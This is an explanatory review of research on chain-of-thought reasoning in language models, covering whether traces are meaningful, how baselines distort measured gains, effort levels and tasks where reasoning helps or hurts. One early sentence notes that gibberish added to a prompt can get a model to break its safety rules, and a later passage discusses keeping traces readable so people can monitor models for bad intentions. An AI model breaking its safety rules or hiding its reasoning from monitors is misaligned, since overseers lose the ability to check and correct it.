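Here *T* is the task, *PA* is the added text (the "prompt augmentation"), LLM(*x*) is what the model writes when given *x*, and Sol(*y*, *T*) means that *y* solves the task. The inequality holds if the added text makes a correct solution more likely. Training a reasoning model then amounts to teaching it to produce a helpful addition for each task. The addition doesn't have to make sense to people. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that adding apparent gibberish to a prompt can get a model to break its safety rules.

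The inequality is also true of a flawless derivation, so it doesn't show which of the two views is right. It describes what a trace achieves but not how. The depth argument partly explains how, and it doesn't require the tokens to be readable, so on this point the theorems support Kambhampati and colleagues. But they also state that no theory connects the meaning of intermediate tokens to the solution, and the theorems count against that. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the final answer depends on what the written tokens record, although trained models may work differently.

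Kambhampati and colleagues also discuss the "aha moment" in R1-Zero's training. A person who says "aha" may be signalling a sudden change in mental state, but in the researchers' view a model has no such state, because its next forward pass differs from the last only in having one more token in the context. The argument is correct in that the text so far determines everything a given network computes. But the pass that produced "aha" had already processed the preceding lines, and the network's internal activity may have changed in response to a contradiction in them. The word "aha" is poor evidence of such a change, and only measurements inside the network could show whether one took place.

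Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which models learned from incorrect or irrelevant traces and still solved problems well. They also cite a study in which people saw a model's answers but couldn't check them independently. Participants who also saw a trace or a summary of one trusted the answer more, whether or not it was right. This result supports the warning about users most directly. The problem would remain even if traces turned out to be meaningful, because a fluent trace can contain mistakes.

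Kambhampati and colleagues cite DeepSeek's effort to make R1's traces readable as an example of misdirected research, and say it made the model's solutions less accurate. Accuracy did fall when DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on readable traces, but later training more than made up the loss on AIME. They also object to treating the length of a trace as a measure of effort. Researchers first celebrated longer traces as a sign that models were learning to reason, and later celebrated shorter ones as efficient reasoning.

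Their conclusion is narrower than the paper's full title, a call to stop "anthropomorphizing" these tokens. They accept that traces can contain meaningful passages and claim only that traces don't need to, so users shouldn't rely on them. They exempt research into how the tokens help the model itself. They also exempt instructions that a model sends to outside tools, because another program has to interpret those.

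Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people should decide whether to trust a solution by checking it, and that developers should feel free to optimise traces for accuracy alone, even if the result no longer looks like language. But several other researchers have urged AI companies to keep traces readable so that people can monitor models for bad intentions. Kambhampati and colleagues read that appeal as an admission that the link between a trace and the answer is fragile, though the appeal also makes sense only if some link exists.

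### Wishful names

The complaint about vocabulary is much older than language models. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show, and may mislead himself and many others. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead, and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

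The same test works on "chain of thought". If the text is called G0034, R1-Zero's "aha" is much less impressive, because its appeal depends on reading the text as someone's thoughts. The unit distance proof is unaffected, since mathematicians can check it whatever the model's working is called. Kambhampati and colleagues partly follow McDermott's advice by using "derivational trace" as a neutral term. But Kambhampati also calls the text "mumblings", which favours a conclusion too, as does "retrieval". The claim implied by a wishful name may still be true, but whoever uses the name has to prove it.

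### Three claims that need separate evidence

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who has helped revive McDermott's phrase, told Quanta that written reasoning makes models more accurate, but the text doesn't necessarily reflect what goes on inside the model. She also said that much of the text isn't useful, so it can be removed.

Both sides accept that the models work. Kambhampati said "We are in wondrous times" when asked about the unit distance proof, and he and his colleagues consider the benefit of intermediate tokens beyond dispute. The researchers Quanta interviewed also acknowledged that failures on certain tasks, especially those of smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest products. Mitchell cares how the models work because people who rely on a system want it to be right for the right reason, particularly when no one can easily check the answer.

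Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating three claims as one:

- **The text helps.** The model is more accurate when it writes a trace than when it answers directly.
- **The text is meaningful to the model.** The model uses what the words and numbers state. If the trace for the pencil problem contains 158 instead of 168, later steps build on 158.
- **The process is human-like.** The model goes through similar steps to a person and has trouble in similar places.

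Text can help a model without being meaningful to it, as when a row of dots gives a network more room for parallel computation. Even text that is meaningful to the model can be unlike human thinking. A network that tracks a million swaps by writing out every row uses each row it has written, but hardly any person would work that way. The unit distance result is strong evidence that models can produce sound, original arguments. It is weaker evidence that the text was meaningful to the model, because the public has only a rewritten summary of that text. It is weaker still as evidence that the model's process resembled a mathematician's.

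An unfaithful trace would also not settle whether a model's reasoning resembles human thinking. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, and note that people's explanations of their own thinking may reveal little about it. A model whose text misdescribes its computation might resemble people in that respect.

The two views lead to different expectations about experiments. The table lists them, as inferred from each side's position and stated fairly strongly.

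| Experiment | If the model reasons through the text | If the text mainly serves as added context |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the trace | Accuracy falls, most on problems with many dependent steps | Accuracy falls, most where a trace would make the problem resemble the training data |
| Changing an important step | Later steps and the answer change to match, unless the model notices the error | The answer often stays the same |
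| Training on wrong or unrelated traces | The model learns much less | The model can still do well if the traces follow a consistent pattern |
| Comparing the trace with internal activity | The model settles on an answer as the text works it out | The text and the internal activity often come apart |
| Comparing trace length with difficulty | Harder problems get longer traces, even when they are unfamiliar | The relationship breaks down on unfamiliar problems |
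| Retesting newer models on old failures | The failures largely disappear | Failures return on longer or less familiar problems |

Removing the trace is the least informative of these experiments, because both sides expect accuracy to fall. Changing a step is more informative, but if the answer stays the same, the model may have either ignored the step or corrected the mistake, as a careful person would. Training on wrong traces shows what a network can learn to do with meaningless text, but R1 and its successors may have learned to use text that means something.

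Bubeck and Kambhampati have already disagreed about why earlier models failed. "The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on some puzzles. Bubeck attributes this result to a training quirk that has been absent from OpenAI's models since GPT-5.5, and suggests repeating the tests. Kambhampati thinks the puzzles revealed a limit on how many steps a model can follow, which newer models have raised, though unevenly. Distinguishing between these explanations would require problems far longer than those in training, not just slightly longer puzzles. On such problems, a model that had learned a general method should lose accuracy only through occasional mistakes.

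## How much accuracy written reasoning adds

Bubeck and Kambhampati would both expect a model to do worse without its reasoning trace, but how much worse is hard to measure. The gain from a chain of thought is the model's accuracy when it writes one minus its accuracy when it answers directly, in percentage points, so it depends on what counts as a direct answer. Models often reason in writing even when told not to.

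Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *Thinking Inertia*. With its thinking mode off, one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still wrote explicit reasoning steps in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions, putting them in the ordinary answer instead of a thinking block. Across the five models that allow thinking to be turned off fully, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of answer-only responses on open-ended tasks from near zero to only about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Accuracy would probably fall further if these models wrote no steps at all, since most of their responses still contained other text.

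### Two ways to get a direct answer

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this problem distorts reported gains. Each model answered every question in three conditions. In the first, the prompt included "Let's think step by step." In the second, the requested baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer but did not limit the length of the response. In the third, the forced baseline, the researchers began the answer for the model and allowed at most 16 more tokens, which is enough for a number but leaves almost no room for written reasoning.

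Ariel and colleagues ran their main experiment on 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters. They repeated it on six larger open-weight models and on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode off. The questions came from the math benchmarks GSM8K and MATH-500; BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks; and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Small changes in a prompt can affect accuracy, so they tested each condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates.

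When asked for only the answer, the panel's models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of questions in both mathematics tests and 32% in BIG-Bench Hard. One model, told to give only the final answer to a division problem, began by explaining that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. Some long answers only restated the question, but an AI judge found at least one reasoning step in about two thirds of the long answers on the mathematics tests. It found one in at most 1% of short answers.

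These long answers made the requested baseline more accurate. On MATH-500, 38.0% of them were correct. On the same questions, the same models got 17.7% right with forced answers and 46.9% with a chain of thought. The requested baseline therefore already included much of the benefit of written reasoning, so comparing a chain of thought with it understates that benefit.

The requested baseline also depends on how the request is worded. On GSM8K, almost every answer was long when the prompt gave no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it forbade working "under any circumstances". In the forced baseline, average accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all six wordings that Ariel and colleagues tried.

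### A gain of 2.7 points or 16.0

On the 398 MATH-500 questions with numeric answers, a chain of thought raised Qwen4-Max's accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested baseline and 16.0 points over its forced baseline. The smaller gain likely understates how much the model benefits from writing out its working, because 79% of its requested answers ran past 16 tokens.

A short calculation shows how far these long answers explain the difference. Let *C* be the model's accuracy with a chain of thought, *F* its accuracy with forced answers, and *w* the share of requested answers that run long. If long answers are as accurate as a chain of thought and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, the accuracy of the requested baseline is *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*. The gain against it is then

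*C* − [*wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*] = (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*)

For Qwen4-Max, this gives (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. The long answers therefore account for nearly all the difference between the two gains.

Qwen4-Max also answered a smaller sample of 100 questions from each of the four tests:

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
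| Forced answer (%) | 90.2 | 83.9 | 75.9 | 63.9 |
| Requested answer (%) | 94.9 | 95.5 | 84.0 | 63.5 |
| Chain of thought (%) | 96.3 | 98.9 | 92.0 | 66.0 |
| Gain against forced (points) | 6.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| Gain against requested (points) | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |

With almost no room to write, Qwen4-Max solved 90% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, while the median model in the panel solved about 26%. In 2022, PaLM solved 57% with a chain of thought. Some of these public questions may have been in Qwen4-Max's training data, so its 90% could partly reflect memory. Either way, its gain from written reasoning was small because it could improve by at most ten points.

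### Which models gain most

Models differ in how often they reason without being asked, so the choice of baseline can change which of two models appears to benefit more. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-122B gained 56.8 points over its requested baseline, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gained 38.8. Over the forced baseline, the Llama model gained more, at 60.6 points compared with 45.8 for the Qwen model. When asked for the answer alone, the Llama model wrote long answers to 41% of the questions, and the Qwen model almost never did.

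Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models in the panel in this way. Switching the baseline reversed the order of 20% of pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500, 18% on BIG-Bench Hard and 21% on HotpotQA. Some of these pairs were nearly tied, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines also changed order. Changing only the prompt template reversed between 4% and 8% of pairs on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. Among the four largest open-weight models, switching the baseline reversed 7 of 18 comparisons on those three tests.

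The choice of baseline can affect conclusions in the literature. One common claim is that larger models gain more from a chain of thought. Ariel and colleagues tested this on several series of models, where the models within each series differed only in size. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven of eight series with the requested baseline but in four of eight with the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series with the requested baseline and eight with the forced one. Of the 20 published comparisons they examined, 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its direct answer.

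Some of those results are less doubtful than others. Wei and colleagues' 2022 baseline for PaLM used examples that showed only questions and answers. Ariel and colleagues found that five such examples cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. So PaLM's direct answers were probably short too, and its 39-point gain is unlikely to be a large underestimate.

Choosing the wrong baseline can also lower accuracy in practice. Suppose a company can use a chain of thought for only a third of its models and asks the rest for the answer alone. On MATH-500, choosing that third by gains over the forced baseline lowered accuracy by 13 points per chosen model, compared with choosing by gains over the requested baseline.

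### Why neither baseline isolates reasoning

The requested baseline includes any reasoning the model writes without being asked. It suits someone who plans to use the model with the same request, because it measures what they would get.

The forced baseline removes nearly all written working, so it better measures what the text adds. But it also changes how the model begins its answer. Qwen3.6-35B, which wrote long answers to only 4% of MATH-500 requests, got 36.2% right when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the researchers began the answer for it. The model wrote too little working in either condition for reasoning to explain the difference. Forcing can lower other models' scores, for instance when the token limit cuts off an answer in an unusual format. A model that has learned to answer after working may also have had little training in answering immediately.

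The correction for long answers did not help on HotpotQA, where many answers are long names, so length is a poor sign of reasoning. Chain of thought added little there, with a median gain of 0.7 points.

### Built-in reasoning and the phrase "think step by step"

Eight models in the panel had a reasoning mode that Ariel and colleagues could switch on. Seven of them were Qwen models. Their average accuracy was:

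| | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 43.1 | 39.6 |
| Requested answer | 56.6 | 53.3 |
| Prompted chain of thought | 95.5 | 90.2 |
| Built-in reasoning mode | 84.6 | 85.5 |

The built-in mode did worse than a simple prompt, largely because between 11% and 13% of its responses reached the limit of 30,720 tokens before finishing, and Ariel and colleagues counted those as wrong. The models that usually finished scored close to their prompted results on GSM8K and above them on MATH-500. On tests at this level, ordinary working of at most 3,072 tokens produced nearly all of the gain. Long traces help more on harder problems, such as those on the AIME.

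In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Wharton School researchers Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether the phrase "think step by step" helps models that already reason. They asked each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times per condition. In five models without built-in reasoning, the phrase raised average accuracy by 4.4 points (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) to 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash), compared with an instruction to answer directly. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. With the phrase, these three reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer to respond.

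The reasoning models could write their usual trace in both conditions, so the experiment measured the effect of telling a model to reason when it was already doing so. The small gains therefore don't show that reasoning itself adds only 3 points, but they are good evidence that users of reasoning models can leave the phrase out.

Repeating the questions also showed that the phrase can make a model less consistent, which average accuracy doesn't measure. With the phrase, the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 percentage points. Working through a problem helped several models on difficult questions but occasionally led them to a wrong answer on questions they otherwise got right every time.

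### Training with and without traces

Researchers can also measure what traces add by training two copies of a model and teaching only one to write them. In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had a large Qwen3 model answer 1.6 million questions twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then took five smaller base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and fine-tuned one copy of each on each set of responses. Both copies saw the same questions, so the difference in their results comes from the kind of response.

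On mathematics and open-ended general tasks, student models with 3 billion parameters trained on reasoning traces matched or came close to 14-billion-parameter students trained on ordinary answers. The benefit of traces was less consistent on general multiple-choice questions, where students with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters did about as well without them.

This experiment also has a baseline problem. Lei and colleagues found that the same teacher model wrote text before its answer even when they asked only for the letter of an option. The ordinary answers probably contained a good deal of brief reasoning, so the experiment compares long traces with ordinary explanations and is weaker evidence about what happens when a model writes no steps.

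Traces also compare less favorably when computation is counted, because longer responses take more of it to train on and generate. Training a larger model on ordinary answers was a reliably efficient use of training computation. Models trained only on traces never gave the best accuracy for the amount of training computation used, but mixtures of traces and ordinary answers sometimes did, mostly with larger models.

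### What more effort adds

Flagship models such as GPT-6 Astra have no off setting, so evaluators compare effort levels instead. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested all five of GPT-6 Astra's levels on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The results are in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*:

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index (millions) | Minutes per task | Seconds until the answer begins |
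|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 | 37 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 | 97 |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 | 200 |

Raising effort from low to medium added 9 points and used about 8 million more tokens, while raising it from medium to maximum added 5 points and used about 36 million more.

The curve starts at low effort, so it leaves out whatever the first stretch of reasoning adds. It also doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of tool use. In many of the index's tasks, the model works in a terminal or business software, and its output includes commands and code. At higher effort, it may run more tests or look up more information as well as think for longer.

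Changing the model can matter more than changing its effort setting. On an earlier version of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 50 at medium effort and 53 at maximum, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 6 points lower at maximum, which puts it at 47 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6 Astra at medium effort thus beat GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum. It also used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, so more reasoning text can't explain its lead.

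With an open model, researchers can measure how accuracy changes with the length of the reasoning, starting from no reasoning at all. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped Qwen3-14B's reasoning traces at set lengths and checked which answer the model then assigned the highest probability. They used 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects with up to ten options per question. If a trace had already ended before a set length, they used the answer it had reached.

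| Reasoning tokens allowed | Accuracy (%) | Points added per 1,000 further tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4 | – |
| 512 | 60.0 | 18.8 |
| 2,048 | 70.8 | 7.0 |
| 8,192 | 76.6 | 0.9 |

With no limit on reasoning length, accuracy was 76.8%. Reasoning added about 26 points in all, more than three quarters of them within the first 2,048 tokens. The gains shrink at higher limits partly because many traces end well before reaching them, so raising the limit affects fewer questions.

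### The cost of the last few points

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, combined accuracy and token use in a single measure for 151 runs on seven tests:

token economy score = gain in accuracy (points) / (tokens with reasoning ÷ tokens without)

A 5-point gain for five times as many tokens gives a score of 1, which Wani and colleagues treat as the break-even point. That threshold is a convention, and someone for whom a mistake has serious consequences could reasonably accept a much lower score.

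They also applied the measure to steps between effort levels. The table shows these steps, with the increase in tokens estimated from their scores. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) tests expert knowledge across many fields, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model and test | Change in effort | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens compared with the lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA Diamond | High to extra high | +0.3 | 1.7 times |
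| GPT-5.5, HLE | High to extra high | +1.3 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | Medium to extra high | +1.5 | 5.9 times |
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 | Medium to extra high | +2.3 | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | Medium to extra high | −0.5 | 3.3 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | High to maximum | −1.7 | 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, HLE | High to maximum | +2.4 | 1.6 times |

Wani and colleagues suggest that the two declines come from overthinking, in which a model reaches a good answer, keeps reasoning, and replaces it with a worse one. But the declines are small. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a drop of 1.7 points is three or four questions and could be due to chance. The table is stronger evidence that the top settings add little on most of these tests than that they reduce accuracy. The gain from using reasoning at all varied greatly with the type of task.

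In the median run with reasoning, reasoning tokens made up 94.7% of the total cost, which includes the cost of reading the question. Wani and colleagues at Lenovo, which sells servers, estimate that running the same open models on one's own hardware costs between 2 and 26 times less than using a cloud service, assuming the hardware is busy most of the time.

### Low effort under a deadline

A score for a completed trace doesn't show how good the model's answer would have been earlier. Carlon and colleagues compared effort levels at equal length in OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. For each question, they cut the model's high-effort trace to the length of its completed low- or medium-effort trace and read off the answer the model favored there. The completed lower-effort traces scored 14.5 to 26.3 points higher than the cut ones.

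When Carlon and colleagues stopped all traces at 512 tokens, most of the lower-effort lead came from questions on which the lower-effort trace had ended and the high-effort trace was still going. When neither had finished, the differences were small and could have been due to chance, so the lead doesn't mean that the models reason better at low effort. High effort could still be more accurate when the model had time to finish.

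Carlon and colleagues prompted Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritize reaching a usable answer early. With a cutoff at 512 tokens, this raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5%. The model finished sooner, but its accuracy also rose by 2.7 points on questions where it hit the cutoff both with and without the instruction, so the instruction seems to have improved the early reasoning too. With a cutoff at 2,048 tokens, the benefit was too small to be certain.

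Stating a token limit in the prompt worked less well. It shortened typical traces by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. On GPQA Diamond, the median trace had about 3,740 tokens with a stated limit of 512 and about 3,925 with a limit of 16,384.

Early answers from the gpt-oss models also tended to be overconfident. After a completed low- or medium-effort trace, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of cases, depending on the model, test and effort level. For high-effort traces cut at the same length, the range was 0.2% to 12%. A user who relies on the model's probabilities to decide which answers to check would therefore miss more of the mistakes at lower effort, even though the model makes fewer mistakes there than in high-effort traces cut at that length.

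## Which tasks gain and which lose

Ariel and colleagues found that written reasoning helped the models they tested far more on mathematics than on HotpotQA's questions about Wikipedia passages. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found a similar split across the research literature. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, making 1,218 comparisons in all.

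| Kind of task | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Manipulating symbols and running algorithms | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 |
| All other kinds | 0.7 |

They also tested 14 models on 20 datasets, with and without written steps. Writing out the steps raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on a set of competition problems. On tests of common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension, the models did about as well without them. One common-sense question asks where on a river a person could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, which a model can reach without calculating anything.

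MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, includes both kinds of question. Sprague and colleagues divided its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from chain of thought. On the rest, answering directly was almost as accurate as using a chain of thought. Because the sign could be in the response, this method picks out questions on which the model calculated something, whatever the subject.

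A further experiment separated setting up a problem from working it out. The models first wrote a plan, either a short Python program or a set of logical formulas. They then answered straight away, worked through the plan step by step, or had an outside program run it. Most of the gain over direct answers came from working through the plan rather than from having one, as the depth argument predicts. In the pencil problem, the plan would be (14 × 12 − 96) ÷ 4, and most of the benefit would come from writing down 168 and 72. The outside program did better still in most cases, so a chain of thought is a fairly unreliable way to do the calculations in problems like these.

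The paper tested models that predate the current ones and wrote steps because a prompt told them to. It appeared in September 2024, the month OpenAI released its preview of o1. Sprague and colleagues asked the models to answer directly but did not force them to, which can make the gains from written steps look smaller, although they checked that the answer came early in the response.

### Images, writing and agent work

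Later tests of reasoning models support part of this pattern. *When to Think and When to Look* (Bi, Bellos and colleagues, 2025) tested open models that accept images, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with pictures in 30 subjects. Each model answered every question ten times. Thinking improved average accuracy, especially for the smaller models, and most of the benefit was in subjects such as physics, mathematics, engineering and clinical diagnosis. In literature, history, art, music and sociology, thinking gave no consistent gain, and the larger models often did as well or better without it when one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. On one question, a 32-billion-parameter model was wrong all ten times with thinking, while its counterpart without thinking answered correctly in a single token.

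Bi and colleagues found that long, unsuccessful traces often stopped using the image, while successful traces contained many more short phrases that referred back to it. The team then automatically inserted such a phrase whenever the model seemed uncertain. This raised accuracy most in the subjects where ordinary thinking had helped least, which makes it more likely that failing to use the image was a cause of the errors and not just a sign of a hard question.

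There is less evidence on writing. Sprague and colleagues had models plan their responses to open-ended requests before writing them, with another model as the judge, and found only a mild improvement. A separate plan may add little because an open-ended response can already contain reasoning. On agent work, GPT-6 Astra's index scores rise with effort, but they are only indirect evidence because they don't separate thinking from tool use.

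More thinking doesn't necessarily help a model detect nonsensical questions. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro did worse than the standard GPT-5.5 on BullshitBench, which tests whether models object to such questions. Peter Gostev, who published the results, said reasoning models often spend the extra time rationalizing the nonsense. Anthropic's models led the ranking, and Gostev suspects that differences in training matter more than the amount of thinking.

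An average gain can also hide losses on individual questions. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) compared three models with and without thinking on 149 puzzles. ChatGPT solved 48 puzzles only with thinking and 3 only without it, a net gain of 30.2 percentage points. Another model solved 37 only with thinking and 25 only without it, a net gain of 8.0. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* looked for more systematic losses and found them on tasks where thinking in words also makes people do worse.

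### Logic problems where proofs made models worse

Sprague and colleagues found clear gains in logic, but *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) reports logic problems on which models trained to write proofs scored up to 50 points lower than models trained to answer directly. The paper's dataset has more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines simple claims such as *p* and *q* using "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Each statement comes with a computer-generated proof, written for the proof checker Lean, that it is true or false.

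The researchers fine-tuned pretrained open models either to write the proof and then the verdict or to give the verdict alone. To measure how well each kind of model handled longer problems, they trained on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median for their type and tested on statements that needed longer proofs.

Tong and colleagues describe each type of statement by its depth and breadth. Depth is the number of distinct stages in the proof, including dead ends in the search for it. Breadth is the number of different statements with a given number of simple claims. "*p* implies *q*" and "*q* implies *p*" count as one statement because only the names differ, while "*p* implies *p*" counts as another.

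| Type of statement | Breadth and depth | Usually more accurate on longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any statement in propositional logic | Broadest, fairly shallow | Models that write proofs |
| Only "implies" | Broad, fairly shallow | Models that write proofs |
| Whether a claim appears in a list joined by "or" | Narrowest | Models that answer directly |
| Pigeonhole problems | Narrow, much the deepest | Models that answer directly |

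The 50-point gap was on problems based on the pigeonhole principle, for a model with 7 billion parameters, the largest the researchers could train on them. Under this principle, if there are more pigeons than holes, at least one hole must contain more than one pigeon. The dataset uses a harder version in which each pigeon may enter only certain holes. Proofs of such statements can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons.

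The main reason seems to be that the models often failed to finish. Models that wrote proofs generally made fewer ordinary mistakes, such as calling a true statement false, but on deep problems they could keep writing without reaching a verdict, which can't happen to a model that answers directly. When the researchers checked the generated proofs in Lean, they also found that some correct verdicts followed invalid proofs.

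To see whether a similar reversal occurs elsewhere, Tong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on a simpler task. Given *B* separate chains, each with *D* symbols in a fixed order, the network must determine whether one symbol leads to another. The networks were trained on pairs of symbols close together and tested on pairs farther apart. When they answered directly, accuracy on the distant pairs fell roughly in proportion to 1/*B*², so doubling the number of chains cut it to about a quarter. Accuracy stayed high when the network first went through all the symbols in the relevant chain.

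Long chains had the opposite effect. If *H* is the width of the network, the longest chain it could learn grew as follows:

direct answer: *D* ∝ *H*; with a trace: *D* ∝ √*H*

When the chain doubles in length, a network that answers directly needs to be twice as wide, while one that writes a trace needs to be four times as wide. The trace lists every symbol in the chain, but only one of them determines the answer, so the useful signal weakens as the list grows. A summary from Harvard's Kempner Institute presents this dilution as the explanation for all of the study's results. The paper uses it to explain only the small task, because the errors on the logic problems appear to be mainly unfinished proofs.

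The results are weaker evidence about models like R1, because Tong and colleagues supplied the traces and used no reinforcement learning. Their models had to imitate a fixed search procedure, including its dead ends, even where a shorter argument existed. A person would settle a basic pigeonhole problem by counting. A model rewarded only for its verdict could learn to count too, and the models that answered directly may have learned a rough version of counting. The study is good evidence that imitating long proofs can hurt performance, but it doesn't show that models do better without written steps on every deep problem.

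### Traces that stop too soon or run too long

Written reasoning can also lower accuracy if a token limit cuts it off. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens four commercial models normally used, then limited them to between 10% and 70% of that number. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of AIME problems with a chain of thought and 53% when the prompt told it not to reason in writing. With a tenth, Gemini 3 Flash solved 17% with a chain of thought and 67% without one. Grok 4.1 still solved 83% with a chain of thought at that limit, and the paper does not establish why.

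They hypothesize that cutting the chain short leaves the model partway through a calculation, with quantities it has introduced but not worked out, and that the model then makes up an ending. A simpler explanation is that many of the truncated responses contained no answer. Carlon and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen3-14B when they read off the answer it favored at the cutoff, so an unfinished trace can be better than none if the evaluator can still get an answer from the model. The condition without reasoning also relied on a prompt to prevent reasoning, so some responses may have included it anyway.

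Cutting the number of tokens hurt reasoning written as code less than reasoning written in plain language. With 30% of its usual tokens, Gemini 3 Flash solved 43% of the problems when it reasoned in code and none when it reasoned in plain-language comments. Su and colleagues suggest that an incomplete program still conveys more than an incomplete argument. But a computer ran the code to get the answer, so the model could write a short program and leave most of the calculation to the computer.

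Traces that run too long cause different problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple extracted the candidate solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces on a set of puzzles. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early, then went on to explore wrong ones. It solved one three-move puzzle at once, then kept rechecking the solution in case the question contained a typo. Each extra check uses tokens and could lead the model to abandon a correct answer. On the hardest puzzles, the model often settled on a wrong solution early and spent the rest of its trace on it.

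### Apple's puzzles and the accuracy collapse

Those puzzles led to the best-known dispute about what reasoning models can do. Shojaee and colleagues chose them because they could raise the difficulty one step at a time and check every move with a simulator. Scores on public mathematics tests are harder to interpret because the questions may be in a model's training data.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
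|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Make *n* red and *n* blue checkers change places by sliding or jumping forward | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
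| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of *n* blocks into a given pattern | Grows roughly in line with *n* |

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and between DeepSeek's R1 and V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens and attempted each puzzle size 25 times. The models without thinking did as well or better on the smallest puzzles and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to nearly zero with or without it. R1, for instance, solved the Tower of Hanoi in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and in almost none with nine.

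The reasoning models also wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse the traces became shorter, although the models had plenty of room to write more. When Shojaee and colleagues put a solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. The researchers took this as evidence that the models had trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. The evidence is stronger for the Tower of Hanoi, where the prompt contained a procedure that leads directly to the solution. For Checker Jumping, the method was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to find the right moves.

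### Objections and Apple's reply

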